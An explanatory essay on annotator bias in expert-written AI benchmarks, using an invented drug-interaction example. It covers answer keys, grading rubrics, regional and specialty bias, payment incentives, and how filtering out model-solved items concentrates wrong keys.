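# Annotator bias in expert-built AI benchmarks, and third-party review as a remedy

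## How experts build a benchmark and what annotator bias is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. For the harder benchmarks, in fields such as medicine, law and finance, professionals write the questions, decide which answers are right and often grade the models' responses. A model's score therefore depends partly on their judgement. Annotator bias is a consistent skew in that judgement. A common remedy is third-party review, in which experts from outside the benchmark team check the questions and answers.

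### One item from commission to score

In an invented example, a company commissions a benchmark of 200 items to measure how well AI models handle drug interactions. An *item* is one question or task, together with whatever a grader needs to score an answer. The company is the *benchmark owner*, which means it commissions the benchmark and decides what goes into it. It tells the pharmacists writing the items that each one must be short, have one right answer and be hard for current models. These instructions rule out some good questions about drugs that have no single right answer, so the owner's judgement affects the benchmark before the pharmacists start writing.

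The owner also decides who counts as an expert. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, candidates had to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task under the project's instructions. A senior annotator reviewed their trial work. This screening keeps out careless workers, but it probably also favours people who interpret the instructions as the owner does.

In the example, the owner hires a hospital pharmacist. She is a *contracted domain expert*, someone the owner or its supplier pays for knowledge of a field. She writes this question: "A woman takes a blood thinner every day. Her doctor adds an antibiotic that slows the breakdown of the blood thinner. What should the doctor do about the blood thinner dose?" She also writes the *answer key*, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. Her answer is to lower the dose by a third on the first day, which is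 what her hospital does. Her judgement therefore shapes both the choice of question and the answer counted as correct.

A pharmacist from another hospital then checks the item as a *third-party reviewer*, an expert who did not write the item and does not belong to the team that did. He decides whether the key is correct, whether another answer could also be correct, and whether the wording is clear. In such checks, the 71 experts who worked on *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, recommended 3,842 changes to its 32,274 draft grading criteria. But *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers quickly form an opinion of an annotator's work, and may then overlook mistakes in it or judge good work too harshly. In the example, the reviewer finds the key reasonable and accepts it.

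A model answers that the dose should stay the same and the patient's blood should be tested after three days. The grader marks this wrong because it doesn't match the key, which lowers the model's score by half a percentage point. If the best evidence favours testing first, the model loses that half point for a correct answer.

Grading takes judgement too, because a key may not cover every correct answer. For that reason, according to *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), anyone or anything that grades open-ended medical answers needs medical knowledge as well as the key. Nor does automatic grading remove the experts from the process. For the prescription-review benchmark in *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), clinical pharmacists picked out the main points of each reference answer, and these points became the *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading an open-ended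 answer. (Usage varies. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, "rubric" means a single pass-or-fail requirement, and a task has about twenty of them.)

### Why experts do this work, and why few people can check it

In the 2010s, researchers built many of the best-known language datasets through crowdsourcing platforms, where large numbers of people do small tasks for pay, according to *Bias in, Bias out*, a survey of annotation bias (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025). This often worked well, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) cites many studies in which crowd workers matched experts. But once models could answer most questions that an ordinary reader can, such as whether a film review is favourable, those questions no longer separated good models from better ones. Benchmarks then needed questions that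 require expertise, such as what to do about a blood thinner.

A second reason is that a computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that AI companies have therefore paid professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like. Mercor, which supplies such professionals, says it has about 30,000 of them on its platform each week. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares their writing of rubrics to designing a bar exam. Much of this work goes into training models, but benchmark owners draw on the same skills and labour market.

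Expert-written items are hard to check because checking one takes roughly the same knowledge as writing it. A benchmark's owner can cheaply ask five more crowd workers about a film review, but expert time costs far more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. The experts had an average of 14 years' experience, the tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and every task received at least three human reviews. Grading a single comparison between pieces of work took over an hour.

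Few projects have that kind of budget, and in narrow fields money may not be enough. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) drew on fourteen clinicians from ten specialties. Seven of them wrote the grading criteria and two settled disputes, so for many criteria the person who made the final decision probably came from a different specialty. For *FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark on drug labels, three expert reviewers from the US Food and Drug Administration judged whether questions were relevant to their work, while annotators from computer science and biomedical data science judged whether the answers were correct. The people who knew the most about drugs were therefore not the main check on correctness, though this division of labour may be sensible because a drug label is a written document.

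### What counts as annotator bias

An *annotator* is anyone who writes items, supplies keys or labels, or grades answers. *Annotator bias* is an error or preference that pushes an annotator's judgements in a consistent direction. Klie and colleagues similarly define bias in a dataset as "systematic, nonrandom errors". The pharmacist's keys are biased if they lower the dose at once wherever two drugs interact, because her hospital does so. Typing "three days" when she meant "five" is a *random error*, since her next slip is as likely to go the other way.

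Legitimate disagreement between experts is harder to tell apart from bias. Sometimes the evidence supports two courses of action and competent people choose differently. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a benchmark on cancer treatment advice, two oncologists each labelled 50 cases. One agreed with the benchmark's label every time and the other 34 times. The second oncologist agreed on nineteen of the twenty cases that the benchmark labelled "unsupported", but on only one of the ten labelled "insufficient info". The disagreement is therefore systematic, but the counts aren't enough to tell whether the bias is in the benchmark's labels or the oncologist's. The second oncologist may have followed good clinical practice where the benchmark's labels followed its own definitions strictly.

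A writer can sometimes avoid the problem by wording the question more precisely. Schools of thought differ on many points in Islamic scholarship, so the reviewers of *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the subject, required each question to name the source, school or scholar whose position it asks for. The pharmacist could likewise ask what a particular guideline recommends. Some evidence suggests that vague questions cause more disagreement than medically unsettled ones. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that physicians made when grading AI answers about health. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that the physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and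 most of the rest remains unexplained.

Annotator bias is the bias of the people who build a test, which is different from social bias in a model. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies social bias, using some 2,400 pairs of sentences to probe models for Nepali social and cultural stereotypes. A test of social bias can also have annotation problems. Annotators who checked the labels on those pairs flagged about 8% of them for reassignment.

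### Why the direction of an error matters

Suppose that model A truly answers 140 of the 200 drug items correctly, model B truly answers 130 correctly, and 60 of the answer keys (30%) are wrong. That share is high, but Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30% of the labels in one well-known dataset are wrong.

If many annotators made the 60 mistakes independently, and no wrong key matches a model's wrong answer, each model loses about 30% of its correct answers. A falls to about 98 and B to about 91. Both scores are far too low, and chance will move the gap by a few items in either direction, but A most likely stays ahead.

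In the other version, one pharmacist wrote all 60 faulty keys, and each wrongly gives the answer as lowering the dose at once instead of testing first. On these items, A answers "test first" 45 times and "lower the dose" 15 times, while B gives each answer 30 times. On the other 140 items, A gets 95 right and B gets 100. A therefore scores 95 + 15 = 110 on the benchmark, and B scores 100 + 30 = 130.

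| State of the keys | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 140 | 130 | A leads by 10 |
| 60 wrong at random | about 98 | about 91 | A leads by about 7 |
| 60 wrong in one direction | 110 | 130 | B leads by 20 |

The number of wrong keys is the same in both versions, but the pharmacist's consistent error reverses the ranking because B makes the same error more often than A does. B's score is the same as it would be with correct keys, so it doesn't look odd. Doubling the size of the benchmark would not help if she wrote the same share of the new items. Bringing in other writers would reduce the effect of her error, and correcting her keys would remove it.

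In the HealthBench data, which cover 186 physicians, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Leaving out the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. These findings offer little reassurance when one person has written nearly a third of a benchmark. The analysis also compares physicians with one another, so it cannot detect a bias that they all share.

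### Writer, labeller, grader

An expert can hold three roles in a benchmark. A writer produces items, a labeller supplies the keys or labels, and a grader judges models' answers. Klie and colleagues divide dataset work in nearly the same way, into production, annotation and evaluation. They also note that measures of agreement between annotators usually do not apply to production. Two pharmacists who label the same answer either agree or disagree, but if they each write a question, the questions will differ, and comparing them reveals little about the quality of either. Bias is therefore less likely to surface by itself in item writing than in labelling or grading.

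One person often holds two roles. A writer who also supplies the key may not notice that her question leaves out the patient's last blood test, because she already knows what she meant. Someone answering from the text alone would find the information missing. When the person who supplied the key also grades, nobody else is there to argue for a correct answer that she did not expect. For *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a second clinician reviewed each rubric. But when at least two of three AI graders disagreed with the expert clinician about a criterion, the case went back to that same clinician, and "the expert's rating is final".

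One reviewer can also hold several roles. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), one senior consultant reviewed the draft rubric and also vetted the prompts, the traps built into them and the specifications for the automatic checks. A mistaken idea of good consulting could therefore have gone unchallenged in every part of that benchmark. The clinical reasoning benchmark with fourteen clinicians was stricter. Different people wrote the criteria, verified the evidence and settled disputes, and a physician with a direct conflict of interest could not take part in the final decision on a criterion.

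Separating roles within a project does not by itself make a review third-party. In *BENCHCOMPASS* (2026), a payments benchmark, a second practitioner reviewed each of 60 cases without seeing the first verdict, and the two verdicts matched in 57. But the second reviewer also belonged to the project, and its practitioners had earlier gone through 30 cases together to align their standards, which may explain some of the agreement.

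### Where the bias comes from

Researchers usually classify annotation bias by origin. Cui and colleagues distinguish instruction bias, annotator bias, and contextual and cultural bias. Their "annotator bias" covers only what annotators bring with them, such as beliefs, habits and mental shortcuts. The term as defined above is broader, because it includes a consistent lean in an annotator's judgements from any of the three origins.

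Instruction bias arises when an assumption is built into the task. For example, Cui and colleagues describe annotators who must label a text as positive, negative or neutral and so cannot record irony. Similarly, the drug benchmark requires one right answer, so a pharmacist who would normally say "it depends on her last blood test" cannot give that answer. The pharmacist's tendency to lower the dose at once, a habit at her hospital, is annotator bias in the narrow sense. Contextual and cultural bias arises when a task is designed around one setting. The answer "test after three days" is only practical with a laboratory within reach, which a rural clinic may not have.

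Cui and colleagues stress that the three origins often act together, and all three may contribute to a single faulty key. Their evidence comes mostly from subjective labelling, such as whether a post is hateful or what emotion a gesture expresses. They did not test the classification on items that experts write, which more often have an objectively correct answer. It is still useful for those items because each origin calls for a different remedy. A reviewer from another hospital may well catch the pharmacist's habit. He is less likely to question the demand for a single answer if he works under the same instructions, or to notice the missing laboratory if he has always had one nearby.

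## Biases that come from an annotator's expertise

The pharmacist in the example lowers the dose at once because years of hospital work taught her to. The owner hired her for that experience, so hiring someone with more of it would not necessarily remove the error. Expertise can distort items and answer keys in several ways, and each needs its own check.

### Conventions that experts no longer notice

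Specialists tend to leave out what everyone around them already knows. One problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, is to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a magnetic system. The problem sets the interaction strength to 1 without specifying which of two common conventions for a particle's spin it uses. Spin values in one convention are half those in the other, and the energy depends on products of two spins, so the two answers differ by a factor of four. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a physicist repaired the problem by writing out the full formula.

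In the same audit, specialists found flaws in 30 of the 50 items in CMT-Benchmark, written by researchers in condensed matter theory. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some of these flaws were wrong answer keys, but the audit doesn't count those separately from missing assumptions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) separates the two for part of BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. Of the 24 problems that experts had fixed in 17 questions, 21 were incomplete instructions. For example, one question asked for a correlation without specifying whether to use expression levels, fold changes or p-values.

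A possible cause is that experts misjudge what other people know. *Data Therapist* (2025), which examined how much expertise a reader needs to follow experts' notes on data, suggests that experts sometimes overestimate a lay audience. This evidence is indirect because the reader of a benchmark item is a model.

*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, points out that an omission is harmless when writer and reader share the same background. It treats an unstated requirement as one that a reader can infer if most models meet it. This test is easy to apply, but it is less useful when most models fail, because they may either not know the convention or lack the ability. An expert then has to decide. Ansari and colleagues count an assumption as missing only if the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously. The Kitaev item meets that standard because physicists use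 both conventions.

To find unstated conventions, a reviewer should attempt the item before reading the worked solution, because the solution reveals them. Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark to outline their own approach first. A form makes the search more systematic. For each question in a benchmark of physical measurements, *ReSTI* (2026) specifies the object, time, frame of reference, quantity, unit and answer format. If a reviewer cannot fill in a line from the question alone, the writer has probably left something out. On a form for the drug item, the lines for the current dose, the latest blood test and whether the doctor can order another would all stay blank.

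### One subfield's view taken as settled

Experts can also disagree about a complete question because they learned to analyse the subject differently. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) gives the example of "social media", which a linguist can legitimately treat as an adjective and a noun or as a compound of two nouns. An annotator trained in one analysis will apply it carefully every time, so asking annotators to take more care won't resolve the disagreement.

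An item from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, shows how an annotator's point of view can end up in the answer key. The item was about speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share of the draft that would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed it to exactly 100%, which is the theoretical value. An engineer could still defend the original answer, so the question would be less ambiguous if it specified exact arithmetic.

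*Med-R²* (2025) explains that evidence-based medicine ranks expert opinion as the weakest form of evidence, because experts tend to choose evidence that confirms what they already think and to overlook what lies outside their domain. Answer keys that rest on an expert's word are open to the same biases, so a benchmark's owner can ask for the best source behind each key and flag the keys that have none. A stronger check is to give the same items to experts from different schools of thought and see whether their disagreements match their schools.

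Thakur, Caspersen and colleagues (2021), in *A Mixed-Method Design Approach for Empirically Based Selection of Unbiased Data Annotators*, similarly compared the effects of knowledge and personal beliefs. They hired over 100 crowd workers from 26 countries to judge 250 tweets about Brexit on four labels, including "inflammatory" and "propaganda", and compared their answers with those of one Brexit expert. The workers also answered questionnaires on racial attitudes and moral values and took a ten-question knowledge test. Workers with higher racism scores agreed less with the expert on three of the four labels, and workers with more progressive moral scores agreed more on all four. Scores on the knowledge test made no detectable difference to agreement.

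The study measures accuracy as agreement with the expert, but people who share the expert's outlook would agree with the expert whether or not that outlook is right. The knowledge test covered the history of inflammatory speech and the Civil Rights Movement rather than Brexit, so it provides little evidence about the value of knowing the subject. The paper's discussion still lists prior knowledge among the factors that significantly affect label quality, which the test does not support. The better-supported finding is that shared values predicted agreement with a single expert on politically charged labels. The owner of a drug benchmark could use the same design by recording where each reviewer trained and checking whether that predicts agreement with the answer key.

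### Local practice written into the key

US guidelines recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, while UK guidance does not routinely offer one at that level of risk. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) turned such differences into 731 pairs of items, each pair with a US answer key and an international one. On average, seven of Google's Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions, even though the prompt named the region. Giving them the right regional guideline cut the gap to 5.4 points. A benchmark with only US keys would therefore mark some good answers wrong and favour models that default to US practice.

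The bias can equally run the other way. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, clinicians relied mostly on Chinese guidelines, and the paper acknowledges that answers based on equivalent international guidance may have lost credit. Some criteria also required a model to name its source, usually a Chinese one, although the prompts did not ask for sources. Models earned 16.5% of the points for matching evidence to a case, compared with 36.6% for applying it. These scores reflect both unfamiliarity with Chinese guidelines and failure to cite sources unprompted, so they don't measure the effect of the Chinese guidelines alone.

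The same benchmark links each medical criterion to a passage in a source and records the document's version and, where applicable, its region. An auditor can use these records to find answer keys that rest on one country's guidance or need rechecking after a guideline changes. Experts can also keep applying old rules after a guideline changes. A 2025 US guideline lowered the risk at which doctors should start drugs for mild high blood pressure from 10% to 7.5%. Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a man with a risk of 8.4%, who now qualifies for treatment that a doctor following the old rule would withhold.

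Where no such records exist, annotators can label the items themselves. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), annotators mark whether a correct answer requires regional knowledge and, if so, which region or country it concerns. A passing mention of a place does not count. An expert from another country can then answer the marked items. Labeling works less well for one hospital's routine, because the pharmacist may not know that other hospitals do things differently. Only a comparison with those hospitals would reveal the difference. A local answer key is legitimate if the benchmark is meant for that setting and the setting is stated in the item.

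### Confidence outside the specialty

A benchmark's owner may hire "a doctor" without specifying a specialty, although one doctor's expertise is much narrower than the whole of medicine. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians, with a median of 11 years' experience, to write plans for 200 cases. The plans followed clinical guidance in about 61% of ordinary clinic cases but only 30.2% of specialist cases. Most of the failures were omissions, and doctors usually write short notes, so these figures probably understate what the physicians knew. Specialist cases may also be harder for everyone, including specialists. Even so, a generalist's plan would often be an incomplete answer key for a specialist item.

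It is less clear whether experts recognise these limits. After seeing a recommendation from an AI model, the physicians left 22.1% of their clinic plans unchanged but only 7.5% of their specialist plans. This suggests that they trusted their specialist plans less, though they were not asked how confident they were. Zhai and colleagues list two relevant flaws in the worked solutions of Humanity's Last Exam: applying a rule where it does not hold, and stating wrong content with unjustified certainty. But these categories describe the text, so they don't show whether the writer had strayed outside their specialty.

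The HealthBench data are also inconclusive. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed at about the same rate whether or not a case fell within their specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician usually graded, and they warn that this test could easily have missed a real effect.

A benchmark owner can measure the problem more directly by recording the specialty of each writer and each item, and asking writers how sure they are of each answer key. Specialists then answer a sample of the items before seeing the key, a method called *blind re-answering*. Writers are overconfident outside their specialties if they are as sure of their keys there as in their own fields, but specialists reject more of the keys from outside.

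### A personal style that models can learn

Even when every answer key is correct, a question writer's habits can reveal the answers. The pharmacist might make the right option the longest, or mention a recent blood test only when the answer is to wait. A model that learned these patterns would score higher without being any better at pharmacology.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such habits in three datasets that crowd workers wrote. The task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while OpenBookQA has questions about science facts and CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday knowledge. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on part of each dataset and tested it on another part.

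They first attached a code to each item identifying its writer. The code gives no information about science or common sense, yet accuracy rose on all three datasets. The rise on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. They then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, it scored below 0.5.

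In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues tested models on items by writers whose work was not in the training data. For each dataset, they formed five groups of five less productive writers and compared accuracy on each group's items with accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without writer code | Accuracy with writer code | Change on unseen writers, in points |
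|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for every group, while results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. A fall could mean just that the unseen writers wrote harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues took each of the most productive writers in turn and moved 10% to 30% of their test items into the training data, keeping the training set the same size. If the items were just hard, accuracy should have changed little, but it rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so BERT had not learned something particular to each writer. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which is far larger and depends less on a few writers.

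These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Current models are much stronger than BERT, and many expert benchmarks have no training set. A writer's habits can still leak if developers train on published items, put sample items in a prompt or tune an automatic grader on one expert's work. To run the same test on an expert benchmark, the owner can proceed as follows:

1. Record who wrote each item, and keep the name out of what the model sees.
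2. Choose one writer. Train a model on the other writers' items, or show it some of them as examples, and test it on hers.
3. Repeat the test with random sets of items of the same size, and compare the scores.
4. If her items score lower, move a fifth of them into the training material in place of other items, and test on the rest. If the score rises, difficulty alone does not explain the gap.

The comparison needs many items per writer. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* test items correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% accuracy, the margin is about 12 points for the pharmacist's 60 items. *ExpertQA* (2023) collected 2,177 questions from 524 experts, or about four each. Spreading the writing over so many people limits any one person's influence but also makes it harder to measure, because the margin with four items is about 45 points. Pooling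 the items of 25 experts would reduce the margin to 9 points, which could show whether unseen writers lower the score in general, but not which writers were responsible.

If one pharmacist wrote all of an expert benchmark's items on blood thinners, holding her items out of training also removes the topic, so the benchmark's owner needs at least two writers per topic to tell style from subject matter. Some checks for multiple-choice items don't need a training set. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for shortcuts and for violations of 19 item-writing rules, such as a correct option that stands out because it has the most in common with the others. Sorting the results by writer would show whose habits need attention.

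### Keeping disagreement or committing to a key

Data from HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, show how often experts disagree when they use the same rubric. Physicians read a conversation about health and a model's reply, and marked whether the reply met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all marks were "met", and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. HealthBench's paper reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and an AI grader. These figures are probably lower because they give more weight to the rarer "not met" marks.

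Borgohain and Mariathas argue that benchmarks should keep all the experts' labels. Under a single answer key, a respectable minority view counts as an error, but the full set of labels would show whether a model's answer was wrong or matched the minority view. This information is often lost in *adjudication*, the step in which someone settles a disagreement between annotators. Klie and colleagues found that dataset builders mostly do this by majority vote.

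Preserving minority judgments is hard with few experts. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties with no minority to preserve. The labels also depend on who was hired, since ten pharmacists from one hospital might all support its local routine.

The opposing view is that a benchmark can't be scored without deciding which answers are correct. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) describes a benchmark as "a claim about what *correct* looks like", which only an authority in the field can make. Giving credit in proportion to the experts' votes still makes such a claim, because it treats the share of votes as the measure of correctness. If six of ten pharmacists would test a patient's blood first and four would lower the dose immediately, a model would earn 0.6 points for testing and 0.4 for lowering the dose, even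 if lowering it immediately could harm the patient.

The HealthBench physicians disagreed more when a question was vague, but not when the medicine itself was unsettled, so it makes sense to clarify the question before choosing between these positions. In the drug example, the four pharmacists might prefer to lower the dose because their laboratories are slow. If so, stating in the question how soon a test is available could remove the disagreement.

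If experts still disagree about the repaired question, the owner can write a separate key for each setting, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did for regions. Alternatively, the owner can accept several answers and reject only those that are clearly wrong. Klie and colleagues note that it is often easier to show that a label is wrong than to find the one true label. Publishing the individual labels alongside the key would let others check how much a model's score depends on these choices.

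Zhai and colleagues set aside 689 of the 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam, and recorded why each was uncertain and what expertise might settle it. This protects the score from doubtful answer keys, but leaving out every uncertain item would tilt the benchmark towards fields in which answers are easier to verify. Among the items that failed the first check, reviewers considered more than 92% of the problem statements valid in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but marked roughly 67% to 77% as uncertain in physics, engineering and the humanities.

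## Biases that come from the contract and the workflow

Even if the pharmacist knows the evidence on blood thinners and has no hospital habit to unlearn, the terms of her work can bias her items in one direction, because they affect who gets hired, what earns money and what an expert sees before answering. Many people work carefully under bad terms, so an incentive is not evidence of biased work. But the annotators on a project usually share terms, so any errors the terms cause will tend to run in the same direction. The owner can also change a contract far more easily than an expert's training.

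### Recruitment through one supplier or network

A supplier that finds people through referrals may send the owner ten pharmacists who trained or worked together. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, compare this problem with bias in surveys. A survey about free time, for example, will overestimate how much people have if busy people skip it. Labels are biased in the same way if the traits that get people hired also affect how they label.

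Suppose that 30% of all pharmacists would lower the dose at once, but 80% of those in one hospital network would. The benchmark's owner asks three pharmacists and uses the majority answer as the key. If the owner picks them at random from the whole profession, the key will be "lower the dose" about 22% of the time. If all three come from the network, that rises to about 90%. With nine pharmacists instead of three, the figures become 10% and 98%, so hiring more people from the network makes the key less likely to match the majority view of the profession.

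Survey researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the group with too few members. Eckman and colleagues describe a similar method for labels, which copies the smaller group's labels until the two groups are equal. But weighting can't add a view that nobody on the project holds. The owner can instead require in the contract that no more than a third of the annotators share an employer or a place of training, and use a second supplier to meet that limit. That means negotiating and training twice, and in a narrow field the limit may leave too few experts. A cheaper step, which Eckman and colleagues recommend, is to publish how the project selected its annotators, so that readers can look for the bias even though it remains.

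### Pay per accepted item

When an owner pays only for accepted items, an expert earns nothing for correctly deciding that there is nothing to write. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tested how well AI systems repair mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments. For some of the test cases, experts looked for real mistakes in protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and wrote corrections. They received $10 for each test case that was kept, which comes to $2,590 for the final 259.

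Under these terms, an expert earns nothing for the time spent reading a sound protocol. If a team made an unusual but defensible choice, an expert who calls it a mistake earns $10. A model that rightly left the protocol alone would then score 0 out of 2 for the repair. The experts also decided which instances to retain, and they gained from retaining them.

None of this shows that the experts lowered their standards. They were supposed to keep only protocols with a clear defect and a scientifically defensible correction. Their average h-index was 27 (a typical member had about 27 papers with at least 27 citations each), so ten dollars probably matters little to them.

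The same project paid reviewers differently for another part of the benchmark, in which Li and colleagues had planted errors in sound protocols. Five reviewers with doctorates checked 400 of these cases and received $5 for each, whatever they concluded. Paying for every case read removes the financial reason to prefer one verdict, but the benchmark's owner also pays for reading that produces no instance. If one iGEM protocol in four contained a usable mistake, paying $5 per protocol would cost $20 per retained instance, twice what the project paid.

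A fixed fee rewards speed. *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal benchmark, paid each expert 100,000 won (about $75) to revise 20 items and evaluate 60. The project estimated that this would take two and a half hours, which works out to about four times the legal minimum hourly wage but allows less than two minutes per item. An expert who needs twice as long earns half as much per hour, so the fee encourages quick approval. Hourly pay would remove that pressure, but the benchmark's owner could no longer fix the budget in advance and would need some way to verify the hours.

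### Bonuses for difficulty and variety

Owners want items that current models fail, and some pay extra for them. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, offered prizes for its best questions. The pharmacist could earn such a bonus by writing about an interaction that takes several steps to work out, or, more easily, by leaving out the patient's current dose, which may be just as likely to make the models fail. She may not notice the omission, because the models' failure looks like proof that the question is good.

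One remedy is to reward experts based on why an item is hard instead of whether a model fails it. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research questions, revised or excluded items that were hard mainly because of ambiguity, inaccessible evidence, obscure trivia or unnecessary computation. This requires an expert to work out why each item is hard, and some finished items will be discarded. GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, tied part of its question writers' bonus to whether other experts answered correctly, which also discourages vague questions.

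Bonuses for variety can cause a different distortion. Contributors of exam questions to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, could choose between money and co-authorship. The payment for up to 2,000 questions was

*P* = *N* × (*r* + *b*) × *m*,

where *N* is the number of questions with answers, *r* is a rate that rises from $0.50 to $0.70 with the size of the delivery, and *b* is $0.05 for exams that need manual processing. The multiplier *m* is 1.05 for one or two subject domains and 1.10 for more. For 2,000 questions without manual processing, a third domain raises the payment from $1,470 to $1,540. The formula gives the same $70 whether that domain has one question or 500, so a contributor could add a few questions from an unfamiliar field just to qualify.

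The contributors were delivering existing exam questions, so they had fewer chances to introduce errors than someone writing new ones. Even so, a target for each domain would be safer than a bonus based on the number of domains. FinFIRST compared its growing collection with a planned distribution, directed experts to the gaps and cut topics that had too many questions. This approach requires someone to design the plan and keep checking the collection against it.

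### Keeping only the items that models fail

Many benchmark owners discard every item that a model answers correctly. This makes the benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the right answer to such an item is marked wrong and the item stays in.

The size of the effect depends on three numbers:

- *w* is the share of submitted items with a wrong key.
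- *s* is the share of sound items that the model solves.
- *m* is the share of wrong keys that the model's answer happens to match.

Of all submitted items, a share *w*(1 − *m*) have a wrong key and survive the filter, while a share (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*) are sound and survive. The share of surviving items with a wrong key is therefore

*w*(1 − *m*) / [*w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)].

Suppose that writers submit 1,000 items, 5% of the answer keys are wrong, and a filter removes every item where a model's answer matches the key. If the model matches a wrong key 2% of the time, 49 of the 50 items with wrong keys remain. If it solves 70% of the 950 sound items, 285 sound items remain, and about 15% of the filtered benchmark has wrong keys. A better model would remove more of the sound items but still hardly any of the items with wrong keys.

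| Sound items the model solves | Sound items left | Wrong keys left | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 285 | 49 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 49 | 34% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 49 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49 | 84% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of wrong keys to sound items by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *s*), which is about 3.3 in the top row and 19.6 when the model solves 95%. Each time the model's failure rate on sound items halves, the ratio doubles. To keep the final share of wrong keys at 15% with the 95% model, the owner would have to reduce wrong keys from 5% of submissions to about 0.9%. A procedure for writing items that was good enough for last year's models can produce a much worse benchmark this year, even if the experts are just as careful.

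When writers are paid per accepted item, the filter also affects which items earn them money. With the 70% model, a sound item has a 30% chance of earning money and an item with a wrong key has a 98% chance. With the 95% model, the chances are 5% and 98%. Even without cheating, writers who learn from what gets accepted may drift towards the kinds of question on which they make mistakes. The owner also needs more submissions to fill a 200-item benchmark, about 600 with the 70% model and about 2,070 with the 95% model.

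The calculation assumes that wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard items, and that the model rarely makes the same mistake as the writer. In the drug example, model B matched half of the pharmacist's wrong keys. If *m* is 50%, wrong keys make up 8% of the surviving items with the 70% model and 34% with the 95% model. The filter then removes many of the mistakes that models share with experts and keeps the ones that only experts make.

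*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) provides some real-world support for the argument. In four of the older benchmarks it examined, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TabFact (claims about tables), the share of mislabelled or poorly written questions was larger than the error rate reported for leading models. Faulty questions could therefore account for most of the remaining failures. Models must also have given the expected answer to some faulty questions, so 2% may be too low a value for *m* on benchmarks like these.

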